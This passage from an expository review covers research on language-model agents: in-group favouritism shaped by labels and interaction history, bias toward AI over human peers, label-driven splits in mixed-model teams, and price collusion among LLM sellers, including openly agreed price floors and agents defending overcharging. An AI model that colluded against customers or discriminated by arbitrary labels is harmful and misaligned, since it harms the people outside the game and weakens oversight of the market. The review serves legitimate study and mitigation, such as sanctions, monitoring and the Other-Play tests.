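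When agents gave up nothing by giving, the label alone led some models to give almost everything to their own group, so history could add little. When agents had to give up something of their own, the label effect fell in all twelve OpenAI models where it had been above 3 points, typically from about 6 points to about 2. Chen suggests that models are more likely to act out their group membership when they have nothing to lose. In a smaller test, deleting the words "you receive nothing either way" cut the share of ten-to-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter, and letting agents keep points eliminated those splits.

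Part of this change is arithmetic. An agent that gives 70 per cent of its donations to its own group has a favouritism of 4 points if it gives away all ten, but only 2 if it keeps five. The same arithmetic enlarges the history effect, because agents with a history usually kept much less for themselves. It cannot fully explain that effect, though, since several models with a history gave all their donations to their own group.

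With costly giving, the history effect was positive in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models and reached about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of them. The effect grew with the number of rounds. It reached its maximum after only two rounds in GPT-5.6 Terra, but was still changing after ten or more in some other models. Agents also favoured strangers with their own label, although the records showed only that these strangers had just joined.

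When Chen hid the labels after the ten rounds, many agents still favoured their own group. But when the candidates also had new names, the favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 models. The agents had been recognising individuals and remembering which group each belonged to.

The size of the history effect depended on the prompt's wording, especially for weaker models. For GPT-4.1 mini, a plain-prose version of the same task reduced the effect from 3.8 points to −0.1. In the nine stronger models, the effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings Chen tried.

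### Scripted histories

Chen replaced the ten real rounds with invented ones to find out what agents were learning from their records. The table shows favouritism when giving had a cost and the labels were hidden, although agents could still recognise the candidates by name.

| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
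| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

After a history of even splits, no model's favouritism exceeded 1.6 points. After a history in which their own group favoured the other group, agents from all 18 models did the same. Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they observed in their group. The reversal also counts against the training-data objection, because an agent reciting human research on group loyalty would not favour the other group.

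An individual's record could matter more than the group's. In another script, each group favoured its own members, but the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent and the outsider had been generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still gave more to the member of their own group.

Chen then tested the conformity explanation in a new situation. For five scripted rounds, two members of an agent's own group mistreated it while the rest went along. With GPT-5.6 Terra, later favouritism towards the group was 2.3 points if nobody did anything afterwards, 6.1 if the offenders apologised, 6.9 if they returned the points and 9.3 if the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. This is what one would expect if agents judge the group's norm by how the rest of the group behaves.

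Chen expected agents to favour their group more after one member won a prize and shared it with the others, but this had almost no effect in most models. A single generous act could improve an individual's reputation without changing what agents took to be the group's norm.

A newcomer can also receive less without any hostility towards its label. In another experiment, where agents could change groups, those running the stronger models gave about nine points to an established member of their group and about one to a newcomer that had the group's label but no record.

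### Models that split evenly

Three of the newest models hardly favoured their own group when they interacted with copies of themselves. GPT-6 Astra agents split their points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 agents did much the same.

Astra's even splits depended on what it saw. After a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, it gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other group. Its favouritism was 5.0 points when the record showed only what others had done, and 0.2 points when it showed only Astra's own supposed past choices. When Astra agents played with one another, they all began with even splits, so their records contained only even splits to copy. Sonnet 5.5 responded similarly to scripted histories. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group much more readily than favouritism towards its own.

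Chen calls Astra a "pure conformist", but Astra could also have been repaying individuals for how they treated it. In the script where each group favoured itself, members of Astra's own group would have been generous to it as well as to one another. When group loyalty and personal treatment conflicted, Astra favoured the generous outsider by 7.5 points. After rounds in which the other group mistreated it, Astra still treated strangers from both groups equally. The evidence that models copied a group norm is stronger for those that extended their favouritism to strangers with group labels.

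Under either explanation, Astra's equal treatment depends on which other agents it interacts with. An operator that tests a group of Astra agents alone will probably see even splits almost every time, so the entropy of the outcomes would be near zero. But if the same agents join a team where each group already favours itself, they may start to favour their own group too.

### Weighing the two studies

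Lee's and Chen's results are largely compatible, although Lee attributes favouritism to visible labels and Chen attributes most of it to history. Agents in Lee's main experiment gave up nothing when they complimented another agent, and Chen found the largest label effects in this kind of choice. Lee also ran a version in which each agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its turns. All six models had a lower average bias in that version. This fits Chen's finding, although the limit also left agents with fewer ways to show favour, and compliments still required no sacrifice.

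The results with hidden labels are also compatible. Lee hid the labels from the start, so agents had no chance to develop or observe a group-based pattern, whereas agents in Chen's test had already seen who belonged to which group.

Chen's study gives better evidence on causes because it changed the label, the history and the cost separately. It does not show how large the label effect would be in Lee's models if compliments had a cost. Lee describes the response to labels as a near-universal property of models trained to follow instructions, but the models that split evenly in Chen's study are clear exceptions. The finding that action counts can hide unequal treatment holds whatever causes that treatment.

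Testing agents one at a time may also fail to predict how a group divides. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) modelled agents that learn both opinions and trust from one another. Some agents judged messages partly by the sender's arbitrary label, and were more receptive to either their own group or the other one. A bias towards the other group could lead to a tangled pattern of trust and opinion. In other cases, the population split into two camps, either along the labels or unrelated to them, depending on how strong the bias was and how many agents had it.

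### When the other group is human

If agents favour their own kind, they could treat the people who deal with them as outsiders. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested this with 64 GPT-4o-mini agents. Each agent chose one of 13 options for dividing points between two others, and received nothing itself. Option 7 treated both recipients alike, and lower-numbered options favoured the first.

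When both recipients belonged to the same group, agents chose close to option 7 on average. When the first came from the agent's own group and the second from the other, the average fell to between 2.8 and 4.7, depending on the payoffs. In one set of options, moving from 7 to 5 gave the member of the agent's own group 4 points but took 5 from the other recipient. Agents went slightly further than that on average, so they reduced the recipients' combined points to favour their own group.

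The bias disappeared when the prompt described everyone in the other group as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a norm of fairness towards humans, which it applies only when it believes it is dealing with one. In further tests, some bias returned when agents doubted that the others were human. This could matter for an agent that deals with customers only through text and can't check that they are human. But the evidence comes from one older model making choices in which it had nothing to lose.

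Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, measured influence instead of points. They gave 12 open models questions with one correct answer, along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The table shows how often each model abandoned its own judgement for the peers' answer.

| Description of the peers | Wrong answer adopted |
|---|---|
| No group labels | 13.3% |
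| AI assistants | 17.4% |
| Humans | 11.8% |
| Same colour group as the model | 16.4% |
| Other colour group | 4.2% |

The difference between humans and unlabelled peers could easily be due to chance. The models therefore seem to have given AI peers extra weight without discounting humans, although they may have assumed that unlabelled peers were human. Most differences between groups shrank or disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. Ignoring the other colour group helped in this experiment only because the peers were always wrong.

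*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable effect of similarity. Its agents had fictional personal descriptions, and they accepted wrong answers more often from peers whose descriptions resembled their own. Removing the descriptions reduced this preference.

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* tested whether eight models would rather delegate decisions to a human expert or an algorithm. It compared what the models said about trust with the choices they made after seeing examples of how the expert and the algorithm had performed. It reports inconsistent biases, so a general claim that AI agents side with AI would go too far.

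### Model names in mixed teams

Teams that combine models from several companies often have ready-made labels. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied teams of 9, 12 or 25 agents drawn from up to five families of open models. In one task, agents voted until at least three quarters of them agreed on a leader. In another, they voted to remove members until only a few were left. The team succeeded or failed as a whole, and no agent gained or lost by being chosen or removed.

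Each round, agents sent their votes and a short message to two teammates. Del Giudice and colleagues recorded which agents then adopted the votes they had received, grouped agents that tended to agree, and compared these groups with the labels. On their scale, 0 means no relationship beyond chance and 1 means a perfect match.

| What agents saw | Match between clusters and labels |
|---|---|
| No labels (compared with the true model families) | 0.02 to 0.08 |
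| True family names | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names (compared with the names shown) | 0.18 to 0.69 |

With shuffled names, clusters followed the announced families much more closely than the real ones. Agents therefore responded mainly to the labels, and only weakly if at all to similarities in how related models write. Teams also divided along arbitrary colour labels, and in one version of the removal task the match between divisions and colours reached 0.95.

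The divisions made teams less effective. On average, teams with visible family names took 30 per cent more rounds and generated 55 per cent more text, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 per cent. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents while keeping them available to the system that manages the team.

Payoffs do not explain these divisions well. In a team of nine with three agents from each family, a leader needed seven votes, so no family could elect one alone. Labels could have been useful in the removal task, where two families together had the six votes needed to remove a member of the third. Yet labelled teams of nine succeeded less often in that task too.

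### Testing the bargaining models directly

These experiments do not test the payoff-based explanation of unequal shares, because agents had no direct financial reason to treat the groups differently. In Chen's single decisions where giving reduced an agent's own earnings, an agent would have earned the most by keeping all ten points. Seeing a history of how others behaved made agents in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models give up more. They kept at most 2.8 points, compared with between 3.4 and 8.7 without a history. Some may have expected others to repay their generosity later, so self-interest could still have played a part.

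The resulting inequality also differs from that in the bargaining models, where both groups follow a rule that favours one of them. In the experiments, each group usually favoured itself.

The demand game would distinguish these two patterns. If each group favoured itself by demanding 6 of the 10 units from the other, every deal between the groups would fail. Agents that learned from their earnings would have to stop, while agents that only copied their own group could continue indefinitely.

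*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a version of this game for language models, in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens, with no mention of group tags in the rules. A direct test would add arbitrary red and blue tags, tell each agent to maximise its own earnings, and let it see the tags and demands of recent partners. Repeating the experiment many times, with tags visible in some runs and hidden in others, would show whether tags lead to unequal rules and whether the favoured colour varies between runs. Swapping the colours would reveal any preference a model already has for one colour.

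The experimenter could then use Chen's method of matched decisions to separate responses to payoffs from imitation. Suppose an agent's record shows that partners from the other group demanded 4, 5 and 6 equally often. Its best demand is 4 with no fallback and 5 with a fallback of 3, as in the earlier bargaining example. With the same record, an agent that responds to payoffs should demand more when its fallback improves, while one that only imitates what it has seen should make the same demand in both cases.

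## How repeated competition leads to collusion

Competitors collude when their behaviour keeps their joint profits above the competitive level at the expense of outsiders, such as the customers of two sellers that keep their prices high. These customers are not players in the game that sets the price, so they cannot hold out for better terms, as an agent that gets the smaller share in the demand game can. Collusion is tacit if the sellers communicate only through their prices.

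Suppose two agents sell the same product for different firms, and each sets a price every day. The table shows their daily profits.

| | Rival charges the high price | Rival charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| Agent charges the high price | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
| Agent charges the low price | 15, 2 | 6, 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one facing Hume's two farmers, so if the agents met only once, both would charge the low price. By keeping their prices high, they earn 20 a day between them instead of 12. Customers pay the extra 8 if they buy the same amount at either price. If the high price makes some customers go without, customers lose more than the agents gain.

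### The threat of a price war

Sellers that compete every day can base today's price on what happened on earlier days. Under the grim trigger strategy, an agent charges the high price until any agent cuts its price, then charges the low price forever. Whether this keeps prices high depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit tomorrow. δ can also represent the probability that the agents will compete again.

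Against a grim-trigger rival, an agent that always charges the high price earns

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ).

An agent that undercuts earns 15 today and 6 on every later day, which comes to 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). If we multiply both totals by 1 − δ, the high price is at least as good when

10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 6δ,

which simplifies to δ ≥ 5/9, or about 0.56. Undercutting brings an extra 5 today and costs 4 on every day after that, so only a fairly impatient agent gains by it.

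If each seller earns C when they collude, D when it undercuts and N when they compete, collusion can last only if δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N), where δ is the weight a seller gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that both sellers must meet this condition, so one impatient seller is enough to end the collusion.

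Punishment can keep almost any rule in place, but it is unusually easy to carry out here. Once a price war has begun, an agent earns 6 by charging the low price and only 2 if it alone returns to the high price. The agents that shared a server, by contrast, lowered their own payoffs whenever they punished.

A price war doesn't have to last forever to deter undercutting. One day is too short, because an agent would gain 5 by undercutting and lose at most 4 in the war. Two days are enough if the discounted loss, 4δ + 4δ², is at least 5, which requires a discount factor δ of at least about 0.72.

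Sellers also have to notice a price cut before they can respond to it. If a rival detects a cut with probability ρ, Keppo and colleagues' formula gives a threshold discount factor of 5/(5 + 4ρ) for these profits. The threshold is 0.71 if agents detect half of all cuts and 0.83 if they detect a quarter.

### Many possible prices

The same reasoning applies to many different prices. Most experiments on pricing agents use a market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Each unit costs a seller 1, and customers choose between two sellers or buy nothing, depending on the prices. The competitive price is 1.47, a seller's most profitable price for a single round when its rival also charges 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is 1.92.

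The table gives the profit per 100 customers and the discount factor that a grim trigger would need at three prices.

| Price both charge | Profit for each seller | Most a seller can earn by undercutting | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 22.3 | No gain possible | 0 |
| 1.70 | 30.4 | 32.1 | 0.17 |
| 1.92 | 33.7 | 41.2 | 0.39 |

Sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 could therefore sustain any price in this range. More generally, a repeated game has many equilibria if players are patient enough, a result game theorists call the folk theorem.

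If sellers set prices in whole cents, there are 45 prices from 1.48 to 1.92. If all were equally likely, O'Connor's measure would give about 5.5 bits, much more than for a choice between two file formats. But customers pay more than the competitive price at all 45, so the entropy of whether they overpay is 0. The exact price isn't completely arbitrary either, since both sellers earn more as it approaches 1.92.

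Charging 1.47 in every round is also an equilibrium, no matter how patient the sellers are. Collusion is possible in theory, but experiments are needed to find out whether learning agents reach it.

### Sellers that learn from a table

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge next in every state, such as the two prices in the previous round. The agent usually picks the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random.

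After each round, the agent moves the relevant estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed. Suppose both agents charged the high price in the last round, and the agent estimates the value of charging it again at 180. It does so and earns 10, and its highest estimate for any action in the next state is 200. With a discount factor of 0.95, this experience gives a value of 10 + 0.95 × 200, or 200. If the agent gives new experience a weight of 0.15, the new estimate is 0.85 × 180 + 0.15 × 200, or 183.

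Because the state includes the rival's last price, an agent can learn to respond to a price cut. Calvano and colleagues found that their algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The result held when costs or demand differed between sellers, when the number of sellers changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price. The rival responded with low prices for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. This pattern is closer to the short price war in the example above than to a grim trigger. A designer can also force a price cut as a test.

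One objection is that this kind of learning takes too long. Calvano and colleagues treated learning as finished only when each algorithm's preferred price in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. At one price a day, that is about 274 years. The table also grows quickly as the number of rivals increases. With 20 possible prices and a memory of one round, an agent has 400 states to learn about against one rival and 3.2 million against four.

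Another objection is that high prices may come from poor learning rather than threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes algorithms that have too little memory to make threats but still reach high prices if they don't explore enough. Two identical algorithms with no randomness can also get stuck at high prices, because they always try new prices at the same moment and so never learn what either would gain by undercutting alone.

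The forced price cut is good evidence against this explanation for Calvano and colleagues' algorithms. If an algorithm had never discovered undercutting, we would have no reason to expect it to start a temporary price war. High prices alone would have been consistent with both explanations.

Some evidence also comes from real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which pricing algorithms raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted them.

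### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices in a market without being trained on it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds. It also wrote plans and insights, which it could read in the next round. The agents did not know how demand depended on price. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion of colluding or retaliating.

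Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The profit version told agents not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The sales version encouraged them to explore and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. Under the sales version, the average price in the last 50 rounds was 1.69. It was substantially higher under the profit version, where some agents charged more than a monopolist would and total profits were close to the monopoly level. When asked, agents under the profit version still agreed that undercutting usually sells more.

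When an agent with the profit version competed against one with the sales version, the profit agent charged more and earned less. A firm that wants its agent to do well against such a rival may therefore prefer the wording that leads to lower prices.

#### Fear of a price war

The agents' plans contained 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of completed runs, replaced an agent's plan with a warning about price wars, and let the agent choose a price again. In 3,024 trials, the warning raised the price by an average of 0.039. A plan to undercut lowered it by about the same amount.

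These changes are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, though each plan could affect only one choice. The warning had a larger effect under the sales version (0.058) than under the profit version (0.020). Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with the profit version were already inclined to avoid price wars.

There is less evidence that a price war would have followed. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depended on both agents' prices in the previous round. If the rival's last price was 0.10 lower, the agent's next price was about 0.01 lower under the profit version and about 0.002 lower under the sales version. With responses this small, a rival would lose very little by undercutting. These estimates come from ordinary price changes late in the runs, so a sudden large cut might have provoked a stronger reaction. Still,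 the agents may have kept prices high because they expected retaliation that their rivals would not have carried out.

Fish and colleagues also told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price hardly changed, at 1.685 with this instruction and 1.689 without it. This is consistent with the theory, because agents in this market can sustain even the monopoly price with a discount factor of only 0.39. They would have to become very impatient before collusion failed.

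In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit version with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Profits were 43 per cent of the way to the monopoly level.

Agents that can talk may collude openly. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could message one another. Agents from every major developer proposed minimum prices or took turns to win. Another language model rated the illegality of each game out of ten. The share of games rated seven or higher ranged from 19 per cent to 75 per cent, depending on which model the agents ran on. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and a single model's ratings are a rough measure.

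### When the sellers differ

Real competitors rarely have identical agents. Keppo and colleagues varied one feature at a time in the same market, using a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. They made agents patient or impatient by stating a discount factor of 0.95 or 0 in their prompts. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Rise above 1.47 |
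|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | About 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |

Differences in patience and information had the effects that theory predicts. In one run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices kept its own at 1.60, and the rival undercut it at 1.55. A difference in model size had little effect, except that agreement took more than twice as long. The larger model tended to set the price, and the smaller one learned to follow.

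Because prices never settled in these runs, Keppo and colleagues conclude that mixing different algorithms breaks up collusion. But prices can be high without settling. Customers facing the pair that was still learning paid about as much as those facing the pair with unequal information. The figures for both Q-learning pairs use the lower of the two final-round prices, so the average price was at least as high as reported.

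The number of sellers needs a separate comparison. Keppo and colleagues measured every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and reported rises of 36 per cent with three patient agents, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. But the competitive price falls as sellers enter the market. Solving the same demand model for each number of sellers gives different results:

| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Rise |
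|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

On this measure, four sellers overcharged about as much as two, and three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price for a market of three. The figure for five sellers is again the lowest price in the final round. Having more sellers made it harder to agree. Prices took an average of 195 rounds to settle with two sellers and 542 with four, and never settled with five. However, the results do not show that adding a fourth or fifth seller restores competitive prices.

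Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged 2.31, which is 57 per cent above the competitive price and well above the monopoly price. At that price, each seller makes a profit of only about 24 per 100 customers, compared with 22 under competition. Prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level when the agents had unequal patience and 42 per cent above it when they had unequal information, so differences between the sellers weakened the effect but left prices high.

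In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee (2026) tested whether models from different companies collude less. Each market had four sellers and ran for 200 rounds, with 20 runs for every combination. The index in the table is 0 when sellers earn competitive profits and 100 when they earn monopoly profits. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Sellers | Profit index | Average price |
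|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | −15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2 | 1.41 |

Across all combinations, mixed markets scored 31 and uniform markets 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The index depended more on which models were present than on whether they differed. GPT-5 nano agents had a low index because their prices often drifted so high that customers stopped buying, not because the agents competed.

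Some of these prices closely resemble conventions. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00, and in 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets the price never moved far enough from there to recover. The agents stayed at 3.00 and called this a stable cooperative equilibrium, although it harmed customers and each agent earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition.

Retaliation was also uncommon once prices had settled. After round 30, Gemini agents responded to being undercut by lowering their own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude agents did so 18 per cent of the time. In mixed markets, agents that charged slightly less than Gemini earned more than Gemini did. High prices lasted partly because agents had stopped adjusting their prices, which does not fit the theory of price wars well.

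### Penalties, warnings and optimised prompts

A penalty changes the profits in the condition for collusion. In the opening example, suppose a regulator imposes damages that cost each seller an expected 3 on any day when both charge the high price. Collusion then earns each seller 7, and the discount factor must be at least (15 − 7)/(15 − 6), or 8/9. If the expected damages exceed 4, collusion earns less than competition, and the sellers cannot sustain it however patient they are.

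Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared a penalty of this kind with two other measures. Garra first repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit version again led to higher prices than the sales version, but the sales version's average price was slightly below the competitive price. The table shows each measure's effect on agents with the profit version, with seven runs per row.

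| Measure | Average price | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 7 of 7 |
| A warning in the prompt about monitoring | 1.58 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages for overcharging | 1.51 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller that sets random prices | 1.33 | 0 of 7 |

The damages grew the longer a seller overcharged. Agents did not know the formula and could learn about the penalty only from their reduced profits. The third seller chose prices around 1.47 and made no special effort to undercut. Its presence lowered the competitive price to 1.38, so part of its effect was ordinary competition. Seven runs of one model can't establish the size of these effects, but the penalty worked better than the warning, as one would expect if agents respond to profits.

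Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, found a larger difference between the effects of enforcement and instructions. Their sellers chose how much of each product to supply, and could collude by dividing the products between them. Without rules, severe collusion occurred in half of 90 runs. A written prohibition did not reliably reduce it. When a separate system monitored the market and imposed sanctions it had announced in advance, severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent of runs.

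Telling agents not to collude does sometimes work. When Keppo and colleagues gave patient GPT-5-mini agents this instruction, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1. But each seller earned only about a tenth of its competitive profit, which gives firms a strong reason to remove the instruction. The studies used different models, markets and wordings, so an instruction that works in one system needs to be tested again in another.

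Firms may also make collusion more likely without intending to. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had a language model repeatedly revise the instructions shared by two sellers, using records of their results in several markets. Tian forbade the model from using the instructions to pass secret information. After three revisions, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly benchmark. The sellers behaved similarly in new markets.

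The revised instructions recommended keeping a stable discount relative to the rival and avoiding ties. They made collusion more orderly but barely changed total profit, because the sellers had charged high prices from the start. Both sellers had the same instructions, as they might if their firms bought pricing agents from one supplier. The experiment does not show what would happen if each firm optimised its prompt separately against the other.

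### High prices without threats

Sellers can also overcharge because they misunderstand demand. In the standard market, if one seller alone raises its price from 1.47 to 1.70, its sales fall from 47 to 26 per 100 customers. If both sellers happen to raise their prices together, each still sells 43. A seller that ignores its rival's price would then conclude that customers hardly care about price, and would keep its own price high. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies how prices rise above the competitive level when sellers fit a wrong model of demand and choose the best price according to that model. It also tests this result using a model of the American rental housing market.

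Economists have usually thought that high prices require either threats or a mistake of this sort. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that neither is necessary. In a simple example, two sellers with no costs compete for one customer a day, who buys from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1. Competition would push the price down almost to 0.

Each day, one seller charges either 0.45 or 1.00 with equal probability, whatever its rival does. The other sets its prices with a no-regret algorithm, which means that in the long run no fixed price would have earned it noticeably more. If this learner charges 0.44, it always makes the sale and earns 0.44. If it charges 0.99, it makes the sale on half of the days and earns 0.495 on average. It therefore learns to charge 0.99. The first seller earns 0.225 on average, and the customer pays 0.72 on average.

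Neither seller punishes the other, and the one with the fixed pattern cannot react to its rival. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that any no-regret algorithm can be led to high prices this way. They also show that some pairs of algorithms keep prices high even though neither firm could gain by switching to another. They conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases.

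Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that this outcome is non-competitive but not collusive, because collusion requires both sellers to be complicit. The learner only responds to the demand it faces, as any good pricing algorithm should. If that counted as collusion, a seller would have no reasonable way to avoid colluding.

Hartline's *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes swap regret, a way to judge each seller separately. A seller has swap regret if it could have earned noticeably more by replacing one of its prices with another throughout. In the example, the learner has no swap regret, but the seller with the fixed pattern does, because it could have charged 0.98 each time it charged 0.45 and still made the sale. If neither seller in a two-seller market has swap regret, prices end up at the competitive level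 on average. The measure can identify both sellers that make statistical mistakes and sellers that have learned to threaten, but Hartline warns that a regulator may struggle to tell a naive seller from a manipulative one.

Other researchers define collusion by its result. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) acknowledges Hartline's distinction but uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level, because high prices harm consumers however they arise. The customer in the example pays 0.72 under either definition, but a designer who wants to lower that price still has to know its cause, since a ban on retaliation would not lower it here.

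## Tests that separate harmless conventions from harmful norms

A designer who sees that every agent has settled on one name, or that every seller charges about the same price, cannot tell from this alone whether another rule could have emerged or who would have been better off under it. To find out, the designer has to change something and see what happens. Rerunning a group and swapping its labels show how arbitrary a rule is, and comparing payoffs shows who gains and loses by it. Hiding tags and forcing an agent to break the rule help show what keeps it in place.

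### Rerun the group

The designer runs the same group many times, varying the random seed, the agents' starting behaviour and the order in which they meet. The entropy of the final rules across runs measures how unpredictable the outcome was.

With few runs, a rule can look less arbitrary than it is. An entropy estimate from eight runs cannot exceed 3 bits, even if ten names are equally likely and the true entropy is 3.3 bits. Unanimous results can also understate entropy. All 40 Llama 3 groups in the naming game settled on M, which gives an estimate of 0. But if Q had a 7 per cent chance of winning each run, M would still win all 40 about 5 per cent of the time, even though the true entropy would be 0.37 bits.

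If agents start every run with empty memories, the designer may also miss an alternative that would last once established. In large groups, for example, some losing words would have persisted if agents had already been using them. Some runs should therefore start with the alternative already in use.

Another test compares cross-play, which pairs agents from separate runs, with self-play, which pairs agents that trained together. Suppose a pair scores 1 if both agents follow the same rule and 0 otherwise, and each run ends at rule i with probability pᵢ. The average cross-play score is then Σpᵢ². This is 0.5 for two equally likely file formats, 0.1 for ten equally likely names, and 0.96 if one format wins 98 per cent of the time. The more arbitrary the rule, the further the cross-play score falls below the self-play score. Unlike entropy, this comparison doesn't require the designer to decide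 which outcomes count as the same.

### Swap the labels

Swapping two names throughout an agent's history can reveal a preference for one of them, as it did with Llama 3.1. The designer can also swap the names for only one of two partners. If the partners then stop matching, their success depended on a shared convention about those names.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, turned this one-sided swap into a training method. In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers, so agents from separate training runs match only about one time in nine. If everyone pulled the tenth lever, they would score 0.9 with any partner.

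A relabelling φ is a symmetry of a game if it leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Here, φ can rearrange the nine equal levers in any way but must leave the tenth alone. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average reward when the players use strategies π₁ and π₂. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the pair with the highest average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all the symmetries. If both players always pull lever 3, relabelling sends the partner to each of the nine equal levers equally often, so the average is 1/9. If both always pull the tenth lever, relabelling changes nothing, and the average is 0.9. The difference between J(π₁, π₂) and the Other-Play average can serve as a test. It is 0.89 for the convention of pulling lever 3, and 0 for pulling the tenth.

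Hu and colleagues tried the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colours and numbers. The five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways.

| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Standard with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
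| Standard with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores were almost identical, so a designer who tested only agents that had trained together would have missed the problem. One standard agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play also helped with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a standard one.

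#### Arbitrary rules that mention no labels

Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that a rule can survive relabelling and still be arbitrary. In their example, two players each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees what the other did.

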